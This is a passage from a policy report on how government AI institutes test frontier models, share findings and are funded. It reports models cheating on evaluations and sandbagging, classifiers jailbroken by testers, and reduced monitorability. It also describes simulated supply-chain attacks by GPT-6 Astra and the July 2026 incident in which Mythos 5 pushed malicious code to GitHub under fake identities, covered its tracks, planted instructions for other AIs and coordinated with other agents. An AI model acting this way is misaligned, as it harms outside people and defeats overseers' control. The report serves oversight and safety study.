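Extra runs don't help if the model gets too few tokens in each one. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, has the best evidence on this. The researchers estimated the length of cyber task, in human working time, that leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability. It was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester with a lower token limit could have honestly reported that no model was able to do it.

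The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, close to the figure the AI minister later gave Parliament. Both the 4.7-month figure and the 2-hour one come from tests with 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million, the trend for models from the past year was about 60 per cent steeper. If the same were true of the longer period, task length would be doubling roughly every three months.

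The institute now tests models with several token budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and checks whether the score is still rising when the tokens run out. If it is, the score is only a minimum. This matters most where a model can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written, but on a set of health questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. Irregular, which is outside government, worked with the institute on AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reached a similar conclusion about small budgets in March.

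Starting early gives testers more time, but companies keep changing their models until launch, so testers may be testing a version that the company never sells. Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones doubled between the two versions that the institute tested, although both had the same name. The institute has considered doing most of the work on an early version and then checking that the final one is similar enough, but it said in 2024 that nobody had settled how to define "similar enough". Preparing the tests in advance also saves testers time, as long as the new model doesn't need new tests.

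The longest narrow cyber task in AISI's collection takes a human 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. By May, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, and accepts that the results understate what the new ones can do.

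Once a model gets a perfect score, the test can't measure how much more the model could do. The institute has been making its tests harder by adding active defences and more realistic networks, but less than eight months after a model first solved The Last Ones, two models were solving the institute's hardest range every time. Harder tests also take longer to build, and the institute already has only a few human timings for its longest tasks. It would have to pay experts for weeks of work to find out how people do on a week-long task.

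### Models that cheat or recognise a test

Models sometimes score well by breaking the rules. In July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had checked for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. Cheating here means reaching the answer through a shortcut the task does not allow, such as looking up a published solution. Cheating did not become clearly more or less common as models grew more capable, and the institute thinks it depends heavily on how each company trains its models.

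Institute staff read the test transcripts behind every published capability result, and another AI model searches for suspicious actions. As far as the institute knows, no model has cheated successfully in its published results, but its checks could have missed some cheating. The checking also takes time that testers may not have before a launch. Asking the models cannot replace it, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that also tests frontier models.

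Transcripts also reveal refusals and problems with the tools, both of which can make a model look weaker than it is. The institute's researchers found both when they reviewed 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025).

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is harder to address. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might do badly on purpose to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 AISI reported that models could sandbag when told to, but that it had not yet detected one doing so unprompted.

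Testers would have less to worry about if they could make a test look exactly like ordinary use, but an experiment from April 2026 shows how hard that is. The institute placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform and tried to remove clues about where it was. AISI reported that the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment was not designed to show whether the agent would behave differently once it had worked out where it was.

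Evaluation awareness does little to weaken some results. GPT-6 Astra's success in solving Zero Energy demonstrates its ability whether or not it detected that the network was a simulation. When a model fails, testers have to consider whether it deliberately underperformed. Tests of how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it stays within its instructions when it has a chance to break them, are the most vulnerable because a model that recognises the test has a reason to behave better than it otherwise would.

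Testers look for sandbagging by reading a model's answers and written reasoning, or by using probes, small programs trained to recognise signs of it in the model's internal activity. The institute found that probes worked well on small models, while reading became less accurate as tasks got harder. Both methods did worse on a larger model using tools. One likely reason is that deliberate failures can look like genuine mistakes, which models make more often on hard tasks. Probes also require white-box access, which outside testers often lack.

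### NIST's unreleased test data

A model can also do well because it has seen the questions before. Developers train models on text from the internet, so once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training data. In July 2026 NIST launched a platform called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) that keeps its test data private.

Outside organisations can supply NIST with a dataset that nobody else has and a task to perform on it (NIST, 2026). Developers can submit models, and NIST runs them on the data in a closed environment. The data's owner learns how well leading models do the task, and the developer learns how its model compares with competitors' models. Taking part is voluntary, and NIST will publish the scores with each model's name and a measure of uncertainty.

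The platform started with three tests and results from one model. NIST wants it to grow in four phases to hundreds of tasks but has given no dates. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three tests involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they don't measure dangerous abilities. The method could still be useful for measuring them, because the questions in a weapons test can themselves be sensitive. NIST hopes the platform will eventually handle sensitive but unclassified information.

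Testers who check models for dangerous abilities already have to keep their questions from developers. The UK institute has said that it needs guarantees that companies will not record tests run on their computers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announces a Google DeepMind trial that uses cryptographically secure environments for tests with private questions. If the trial works, testers may no longer have to rely on a company's promise not to record them.

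NIST is also working on advice for organisations that want to design their own tests. It published a draft four-stage method in August and took comments until 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

### What governments add to company and private tests

Companies test their own models and pay private evaluators, some of which are very good. A government tester needs to offer something neither can, and its most distinctive advantage is secret knowledge.

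Governments' sensitive knowledge matters most at the beginning of a test, when testers decide which harms to worry about. The AI Security Institute says that detailed risk modelling often depends on highly sensitive information about particular ways of causing harm and the people who might use them. A company's biologists can check whether a model knows what is in the textbooks, but an official who knows why a secret weapons programme failed can check whether the model helps with the step that caused the failure. The same official might recognise that an alarming answer is useless in practice, which could keep a company from restricting its model unnecessarily. Governments can't simply give companies this knowledge, because it could help the people governments are worried about.

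The advantage is probably smaller in cybersecurity. Private companies employ excellent hackers, and many software flaws are public. Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra broadly agree with the government's, and the institute has worked with Irregular on research. Intelligence agencies can still help interpret the results. They know what hostile states can already do without AI and have a better idea than most of how well real power stations and banks are defended, so they are better placed to say whether a model that solves Zero Energy gives an attacker anything new.

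Governments can also compare different companies' models on equal terms. Each developer chooses its own prompts, tools and budget when testing its models, but an agency with access to several companies' models can test them all the same way. A private evaluator could do this too if enough companies gave it access, but it may depend on those companies for income.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the secret knowledge improves the tests. The published British results come from simulated networks and question sets that a well-funded private laboratory could probably build, and the classified work is not public. The US government has kept even its unclassified testing framework private. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents,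 according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A government can keep its questions secret and still publish how many times the testers ran each task, how large a budget they gave the model and whether its safeguards were on. Without those facts, even an expert can't tell whether a reassuring result only reflects a weak test.

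## Who receives the findings and what they do with them

Only the developer can change a closed model, so a government test does most to prevent harm when its findings reach the developer before release. Security agencies can use the same findings to prepare defences, ministers to make policy, and buyers to choose a product. British and American testing rests on voluntary agreements, so the testing agencies and the companies largely decide between themselves who sees which findings.

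### Fixes by developers

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of government testing that was unusually specific about flaws that had led to fixes. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) describes how the US centre had moved beyond measuring dangerous abilities and begun looking for security flaws in products such as ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. According to OpenAI, the centre found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent. By combining them with a trick for hijacking the agent, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer it was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

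The UK institute started attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, as an ongoing programme not tied to any one launch. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's software and to others by retraining the systems that monitor for misuse.

Anthropic let both agencies test its classifiers, which are programs that scan conversations for dangerous content. The testers got past an early version by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic fixed that weakness. The testers also found a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many forbidden requests. It disguised harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic said this led it to redesign its safeguards, because blocking one method would not have been enough.

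The companies wrote these accounts and have an incentive to describe problems they have already solved, so readers learn little about findings that a developer disputed, postponed or ignored. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. The US centre may have reported flaws privately, but outsiders cannot tell.

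The flaws that companies say they fixed were mostly in the software around the model. An engineer can repair a bug in a product or a hole in a filter within days. But if the model tends to exceed its instructions, the developer may have to retrain it. No patch will remove a model's ability to find software flaws without also making it worse at programming.

### Security agencies, ministers and allies

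In Britain, findings reach the people in charge partly through personal connections. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. The institute has also worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use advanced AI. Warnings can travel quickly through such connections, but the connections may disappear when people change jobs.

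The US centre has similar access to specialists in other agencies, but it seems to have had less influence when the administration put export controls on Mythos and Fable in June 2026. The centre appears to have tested the model only days earlier, and its director had reportedly been briefed on what it could do. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Outsiders cannot see the classified advice, so the centre may have had more influence than this account suggests.

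Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the administration had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Supporters thought this could give the centre more prominence. Critics feared that the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Both could be right, since officials who pay more attention to the findings also have more reason to care how they are presented.

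Allied governments receive findings under separate agreements. In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models. They published the results of joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. AISI, the UK institute, records that it agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and that Britain and Germany announced a collaboration the next month.

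A government can tell an ally what it found without handing over the model, which could have reduced the effect of the American request in September that Britain wait its turn. But the ally has to trust someone else's test, and a developer's confidentiality terms may limit how much detail it gets. Open models avoid both problems because any institute can download the same files and repeat the work. This probably helps explain why the British and American testers could publish their joint assessment of Kimi K3 so soon after its release.

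### What companies' safety reports include

Developers publish a safety report, often called a system card, with each major model. Customers are most likely to come across a government result there, but the company decides what to include and how prominently to present it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has a short section on the UK institute's tests of monitorability, which is how easily a person or another AI model can spot misbehaviour, chiefly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Such monitoring is less useful if the model can solve hard problems without writing anything down. The institute tested Astra on competition mathematics with no written reasoning and estimated its time horizon, the length of problem it could solve in half of its attempts, at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers also told each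 model to follow a rule about the form of its reasoning. Astra followed the rule on 93 per cent of samples and Sol on 48 per cent, so Astra has more control over what a monitor would see.

The institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. It said it had not tested whether Astra actually evades monitors, and that it "makes no claims about the overall monitorability of the model". It also reported that it had little time and could not finish its tests of Astra working as an agent, and that some of the mathematics problems might have been in the training data.

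It is hard to tell who chose that wording. The disclaimer would suit the institute, because it stops OpenAI from presenting the test as an endorsement, and it would also suit OpenAI, because it softens an unwelcome result. The section does include one awkward practical finding, that OpenAI's system often failed to provide summaries of the model's reasoning, with up to 80 per cent missing on long simulated cyber tasks. The institute warned that this could undermine monitoring if it continued after release, but the section does not mention a fix.

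OpenAI's own tests supported the same conclusion. In one, which compared reasoning of similar length, Astra followed such rules 60.9 per cent of the time and Sol 16.1 per cent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a one-page summary of the card, lists the decline in monitorability among its seven main points. But it mentions no government test, so anyone who reads only the summary will not learn that British testers had raised the same concern.

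### The UK report on GPT-6 Astra

On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI called the model its most aligned and supported the claim with results from its own test. The test, informed by the Hugging Face incident, measured whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

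The UK institute's results made Astra look considerably worse than Sol, whereas OpenAI's figures had made it look much safer. The institute had tested Astra before release, and it published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) on 28 September, 25 days after the launch. A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on. The testers had asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026), Astra carried out a full attack on an open-source project outside the task in 29.2 per cent of runs. Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 never did on a smaller set of tests.

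The institute ran these tests in Petri, a tool that uses language models to simulate the whole environment, so no real project was at risk. In a typical run, Astra chose an outside project, wrote malicious code for it and invented people to submit the code for review. Sometimes it sent harmless contributions first or had other fake accounts post supportive comments. In some runs it argued with security reviewers who had correctly identified the problem.

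Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated message always told it to use its best judgement, and the model sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that no human had written it.

Both sets of figures could be accurate, because the tests put the models in different situations. A model that has learned to behave well in one kind of situation may still misbehave in another. OpenAI seems to have recognised the risk of overinterpreting its result. On 9 September it revised the system card to explain how a test of this kind related to the model's training and to the Hugging Face incident. It also added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

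The institute said the main limitation of its test was that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently as a result. The testers had also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block unauthorised cyber activity. For both reasons, the 29.2 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often the public version would attack anyone. The comparison between models is more informative, although it would be misleading if Astra was better than Sol at recognising the simulation.

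The institute then took the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack and told the model more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52 per cent) to 4 of 49 (about 8 per cent). A company using Astra for security work could not have learned this from OpenAI's figure of zero. With the institute's result, it could rewrite its instructions the same day, while still not relying on them completely.

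The institute does not seem to have lost its access by publishing the report. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, dated 1 December 2026, covers both models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which almost certainly required OpenAI's help.

The AI Security Institute has also been open about its own mistakes. It disclosed its July testing incident a week after discovering it, reporting that agents had acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge and cataloguing 19 separate actions. The models involved were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The disclosure embarrassed the institute as well as the two companies, which makes it harder to accuse the institute of publishing only findings that make it look good.

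### American reports on Chinese models

The US centre's best-known public reports are about Chinese models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models with "shortcomings and risks" in the title. In May 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, using nine public benchmarks and a test of its own. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, praised this work in *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms".

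American models appear in such reports mainly as baselines. Since the joint reports of 2024, the centre has shared its findings about unreleased American models mostly with the companies and other parts of the government. It has therefore treated domestic and foreign companies differently.

Some of the difference comes from how the centre gets the models. It can download an open Chinese model like anyone else, and it owes the developer no confidentiality. An American company that hands over an unreleased model expects some discretion in return, and can fix flaws before they become public. The difference also reflects policy. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told the centre to study Chinese models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results as appropriate.

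None of this makes the findings about Chinese models wrong. The UK institute put its name to the Kimi K3 results, and it has no mandate to promote American products. But accurate reports can still mislead a buyer if they describe one country's products in detail and mostly omit the other's. Someone choosing between DeepSeek and an American model could read a government account of DeepSeek's security flaws, but would have to rely largely on the American company for information about its own model's flaws.

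The UK institute has published critical findings about both American and Chinese models, which looks more even-handed, but the companies involved (OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot) are all foreign to Britain. Its treatment of Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would be a better test of even-handedness. AISI's list of blog posts up to late October 2026 includes a research partnership with Google DeepMind but no post devoted to testing one of the company's models. The institute may well have reported such tests elsewhere, or had less to report.

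### The June 2026 halt

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the US centre to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The pause was to last while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, which the president had signed a week earlier. The centre could still test models and share results inside the government.

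The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House did not publicly explain how the centre's reports would add to that danger. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a wider debate in Washington over who should assess powerful models. Some officials told the Journal that the executive order had given a new group work that the centre was already doing, so rivalry over that work may have been as much a reason for the halt as secrecy.

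The security argument is weaker because the UK institute had already published its detailed results on Mythos Preview in April and May. An attacker who wanted to know which model was best at hacking could read that on a British government website. The American reports may have contained more sensitive detail, but officials could have removed it and published the rest.

Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. He supported the administration's efforts to protect critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise. But he argued that open findings help later researchers and the companies and organisations that build tests, and he asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had called for a stronger centre the week before the Journal's report. The administration's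 opponents objected too.

The halt was not complete, as the centre and the UK institute published their assessment of Kimi K3 in July. This fits the earlier pattern of reports on Chinese models, although the British partner may also have made publication easier. Even reports on Chinese models had become narrower. Khanna (2026) cites reporting that the centre's latest evaluations left out results on propaganda and censorship, which the AI Action Plan had singled out.

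In a letter on 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, asked the commerce secretary for the specific justification for blocking the centre's reports and removing documents about its testing agreements from public view. He also asked whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and how the department would respond to the weaknesses in Kimi K3's safeguards. He asked for answers by 1 September, but a letter from one member of the minority party cannot compel a reply.

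The White House said in early August that its framework under the executive order was complete, which removed the most obvious reason for a temporary pause in publishing. In November, ABC News still said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

### Whether governments should publish

Buyers benefit most directly when governments publish their findings. A hospital or a bank cannot run its own attack simulations, and the Astra report shows how far a government result can differ from the developer's. Publication also lets other researchers spot a weak test or try to repeat the result, so that the testers' mistakes can be corrected. Mistakes in a secret test may influence government decisions for years.

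Defenders also need time. AISI reported in July 2026 that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. When a leading closed model reaches a dangerous level, network operators may have only those few months before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. They are more likely to use the time well if someone tells them which capabilities to expect.

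The risk from publication depends largely on what the testers found. A general statement that a released model can break into a certain kind of network gives attackers fairly little, because they can try the model themselves. Exact instructions for getting past its safeguards are much more useful to them, at least until the developer fixes the weakness. Detailed findings about biological weapons may stay dangerous indefinitely, because a virus can't be fixed with a software update. Even a successful attack on safeguards can be worth publishing in some form. In February 2026 the UK institute announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The method helps developers test their defences, but announcing it also let attackers know that such a method exists.

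Companies also have legitimate secrets. During the testing of Astra, private testers could see which layer of OpenAI's safeguards had blocked a request. A full account of those tests would show competitors and attackers part of how the defences work. A score or a success rate reveals much less. Developers might still dislike publishing it because it is embarrassing, but embarrassing results are often the ones customers most need.

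Companies that dislike publication could stop handing over models. This is a serious concern for an agency without legal powers, and it is the best argument for some restraint in publishing. In Britain, OpenAI kept cooperating after a very unflattering report, which suggests that the risk is manageable, at least for an institute that developers find useful. But this is only one example, and a company might react differently if a report caused it to lose a large contract.

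Governments also have options between full publication and silence. The simplest is a summary that gives the main result, the testing conditions and the limits but omits dangerous details. OpenAI does something similar when it publishes a shortened version of its internal report on safeguards. Governments can also combine results from several companies without naming them, as the UK institute did with some of the safeguard results in its *Trends Report*. This helps policymakers follow the trend but doesn't help customers choose a product.

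Delayed publication is modelled on computer security, where researchers usually report a flaw privately and give the maker time to fix it before they announce it. The UK institute and the National Cyber Security Centre have explored how far this practice can work for AI safeguards. It suits a flaw in a filter better than a dangerous ability, for which there may never be a fix. If there is no fix, a government could base the delay on how long defenders need to prepare.

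A delay also needs an end date. If the US centre had promised a summary within, say, 60 days of each model's release, the administration would have had to justify every extension. The June instruction instead tied the pause to implementing an executive order, and officials could decide when that was finished.

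## Whether the agencies have the staff, money and secure systems

An agency that promised to publish its findings by a fixed date would need enough people to finish its tests in time. Some must be AI researchers, who build the tests and get the best performance out of a model. Others must know hacking, biology or chemistry well enough to tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds alarming. They need computing power, reliable test software and a secure place to work. Security matters more here than in most laboratories because an intruder might be able to use several companies' best models with the safeguards off. The agency also needs leaders who stay long enough to earn the companies' trust.

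Judged by that list, Britain has built a serious laboratory with some weaknesses, while the United States has a much smaller one that has struggled to keep a director.

### Budgets and staff

When Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs the UK's AI Security Institute, joined the government in June 2023, he found one AI researcher in the science department. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to his progress report for the institute. It had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to the Civil Service's advert for a new director, *Director AISI*, which was online by mid-June 2026. Ministers claimed in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that the institute's testing team was the biggest of any government-backed AI body.

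The institute's funding has grown less steadily than its staff. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), its parent ministry until the merger of July 2026, allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years (DSIT, 2025). That was a 9 per cent cut before inflation, and DSIT said the money was meant "to maintain current operations". DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, published in July 2026, repeated the four-year total of £240 million, so the plan had not changed by then.

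A flat budget makes thorough testing harder as models improve, because the tests need more computing power. The institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). HM Treasury responded to wider worries about AI security on 24 October by announcing an additional £120 million for the institute in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the institute spends this evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year.

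The US centre gets $10 million a year. The Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November 2026 put this at about one-eighth of the British budget, which seems to leave out the October funding. The institute's regular £60 million is worth about $80 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million to $161 million. The October funding would add £40 million a year, making the British budget more than 13 times the American one.

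The institute's £60 million works out at roughly £300,000 for each of its 200 employees, which has to cover computing and research grants as well as pay. At the same cost per head, the US centre's $10 million would support about 25 people. The centre may employ more than that by spending less on costs other than pay, and it gets help from other agencies that doesn't appear in its budget. But its mandate also covers much besides testing.

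The European AI Office's staffing is hard to compare with that of the other agencies because its staff also have to interpret and enforce a law, so total headcount is a poor guide to how many of them can test a model. The European Commission could make up for a shortage of testers by using its power to appoint independent experts, as long as it can find experts who are not already working for the companies.

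Computing power is a British strength. The AI Security Institute says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public supercomputing. This is very useful for testing open models but much less useful for closed ones, which normally stay on their developers' computers.

Software is cheaper to share. The institute has offered Inspect, its system for running evaluations, for free since April 2024, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it. A small agency can so start with tools Britain has already paid for. The US centre also benefited from British work when the two agencies tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones.

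### Changes at the top

The US centre lost two directors between April and July 2026. The first lost the job within days of being hired in April. The second, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST, the centre's parent body, has since also served as its acting director. ABC News reported in November that the centre had lost other staff too.

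An acting director with another demanding job has less time to negotiate with companies or defend the centre inside the government. The centre had no permanent leader when the White House finished its testing framework in August, or when members of Congress asked why the centre's public reports had stopped.

Britain has also changed directors, though with less disruption. A former GCHQ official ran the institute on an interim basis from September 2025. The June advert described the next director and the chief research officer as equal leaders, with the director responsible for policy, national security and operations and the research officer for science. De Zoete and Burnikell both held the title of director by 30 November 2026, when the institute published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Jade Leung, the institute's longtime chief technology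 officer, became vice-chair in September and would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The institute's senior scientists have stayed longer than its directors. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield were leading its research in May 2024, and the institute still listed both among its leaders in mid-2026. Their staying probably matters more to the quality of the tests than the turnover of directors.

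### Pay and recruitment

AI companies can pay staff more than public pay limits allow. In February 2026 DSIT offered up to £174,000 a year for a director general to run its work on AI and other emerging technology (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*). This was one of the ministry's most senior posts. Companies compete for many of the same people and can offer shares as well as a salary, and those shares may be worth far more if the company keeps growing.

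Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the institute pays less than the private sector but think it still recruits well. It can offer work that few employers can match, because its researchers see unreleased models from several rival companies and ministers listen to what they find. Some of its leaders came from the companies it tests. Leung used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and Irving and Summerfield's previous employers include OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These leaders know how developers work and what to ask them for. Junior staff who hope to join those companies might be less keen to annoy them.

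The institute also had to hire faster. The British civil service normally fills posts through fair and open competition, which can take months. The people the institute wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

The commission, which regulates civil service hiring, can legally exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the service justify it. In 2024 the institute argued that it had to set up quickly and needed skills that the rest of government did not have. The commission responded by piloting "Class Approvals", which let the institute appoint a small number of people itself, within agreed limits on the type of job and the selection process. Candidates still faced several technical and behavioural interviews. The commission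 monitored the results, expanded the pilot and later offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

These exemptions give the institute specialists for a fixed period. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025), for example, lists a head of testing appointed in April 2025 on a 24-month approval. Two years may suit someone on a break from a company or a university, but the institute then has to persuade them to stay through another hiring route or find a replacement. A head of testing who leaves takes a lot of knowledge about what went wrong in earlier tests. Hiring without open competition also favours people already known to the field. The commission tries to limit that risk by publishing the exemptions it approves for senior posts.

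### The July 2026 testing incident

At the end of July 2026, AI agents that the institute was testing attacked people outside it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the testing began as a routine comparison between an existing cyber range and a new one. Testers ran seven models 122 times in total, including 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the institute's other systems. The testers had switched off the developers' cyber filters. They had also left the agents connected to the open internet so that the agents could download the tools they needed.

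Between 25 and 28 July, some agents used that connection against outsiders. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

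The same agent sent messages and files to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. It also planted hidden instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might find and follow them. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

On the Tuesday morning, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code on GitHub. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert and cut off internal access to the most capable models.

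A review of all 122 runs found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, spread across nine of its 43 runs, and Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none. These rates come from one difficult exercise with unusual settings, so they don't show how often either model would attack someone in ordinary use.

The investigation found no resulting harm. A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public was suspicious of it and opened it in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledged that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

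No agent broke out of its virtual machine. The agents in the July exercise did not need to, because their testers had given them internet access. The institute had paid a good deal of attention to the risk of escape. In March it released a benchmark for testing whether agents could escape such environments, and on 7 July it described using frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform, as the list of posts from AISI shows.

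The institute blamed several factors, including the difficulty of the task and a faulty prompt that, in some runs, led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to go beyond the task's limits to succeed. But agents also misbehaved in runs with the right instructions. Nobody had told them not to attack outsiders or deceive people, since models trained to behave well had not clearly needed such instructions before. General network security monitoring raised the alarm. Nobody had set up a system to watch the agents as they worked, which might have caught them sooner.

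The institute acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It already had fine-grained network controls on all its evaluations except its cyber ranges, even though the models' task there involved hacking.

In response, AISI planned the same kind of controls for its cyber ranges, and live monitoring that could block an agent's actions. It also planned to check that each task was correctly set up and solvable as intended. Staff would have to justify internet access each time. AISI started auditing past evaluations and said it would ask METR, the nonprofit evaluator, for an independent review. On 1 October, AISI said it had made security changes to its frontier evaluations and that some work remained.

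The institute published a further investigation, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on 23 October. Researchers replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Testers therefore cannot rely on the model's judgement to contain a test, and the network controls matter more than any change to the prompt.

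### Whether a company would have done better

AI companies pay more than any government and know their own models better than anyone else, but they had similar failures the same summer. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, and AISI pointed to recent incidents reported by OpenAI and Anthropic. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

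Much of the fault in July therefore lay in practices common to the whole field. Frontier testers had normally given agents internet access and switched off filters, and a private contractor trying to measure a model's full ability would have had the same reasons to do both. AISI does not mention low pay, slow procurement or a shortage of staff in its explanation. The faulty prompts and the lack of live monitoring were the institute's own engineering mistakes, but a company could also have made them.

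The institute handled the aftermath fairly well. It told GitHub and other affected parties, and it disclosed the incident publicly within a week. Australia waited much longer to hear about the Medicare breach, but the comparison is fair only if OpenAI knew about that breach well before September.

A government has more to lose than a company from such an accident. If a government's agent attacks a stranger's software project, the authorities to whom the victim would normally complain are themselves responsible, and the victim may be in another country. Government evaluators also test many companies' models with the filters off, so one badly designed test can release dangerous behaviour from several of them. They therefore have good reason to spend more on containment than a single developer would, even if it makes some tests less realistic.

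### Borrowed experts

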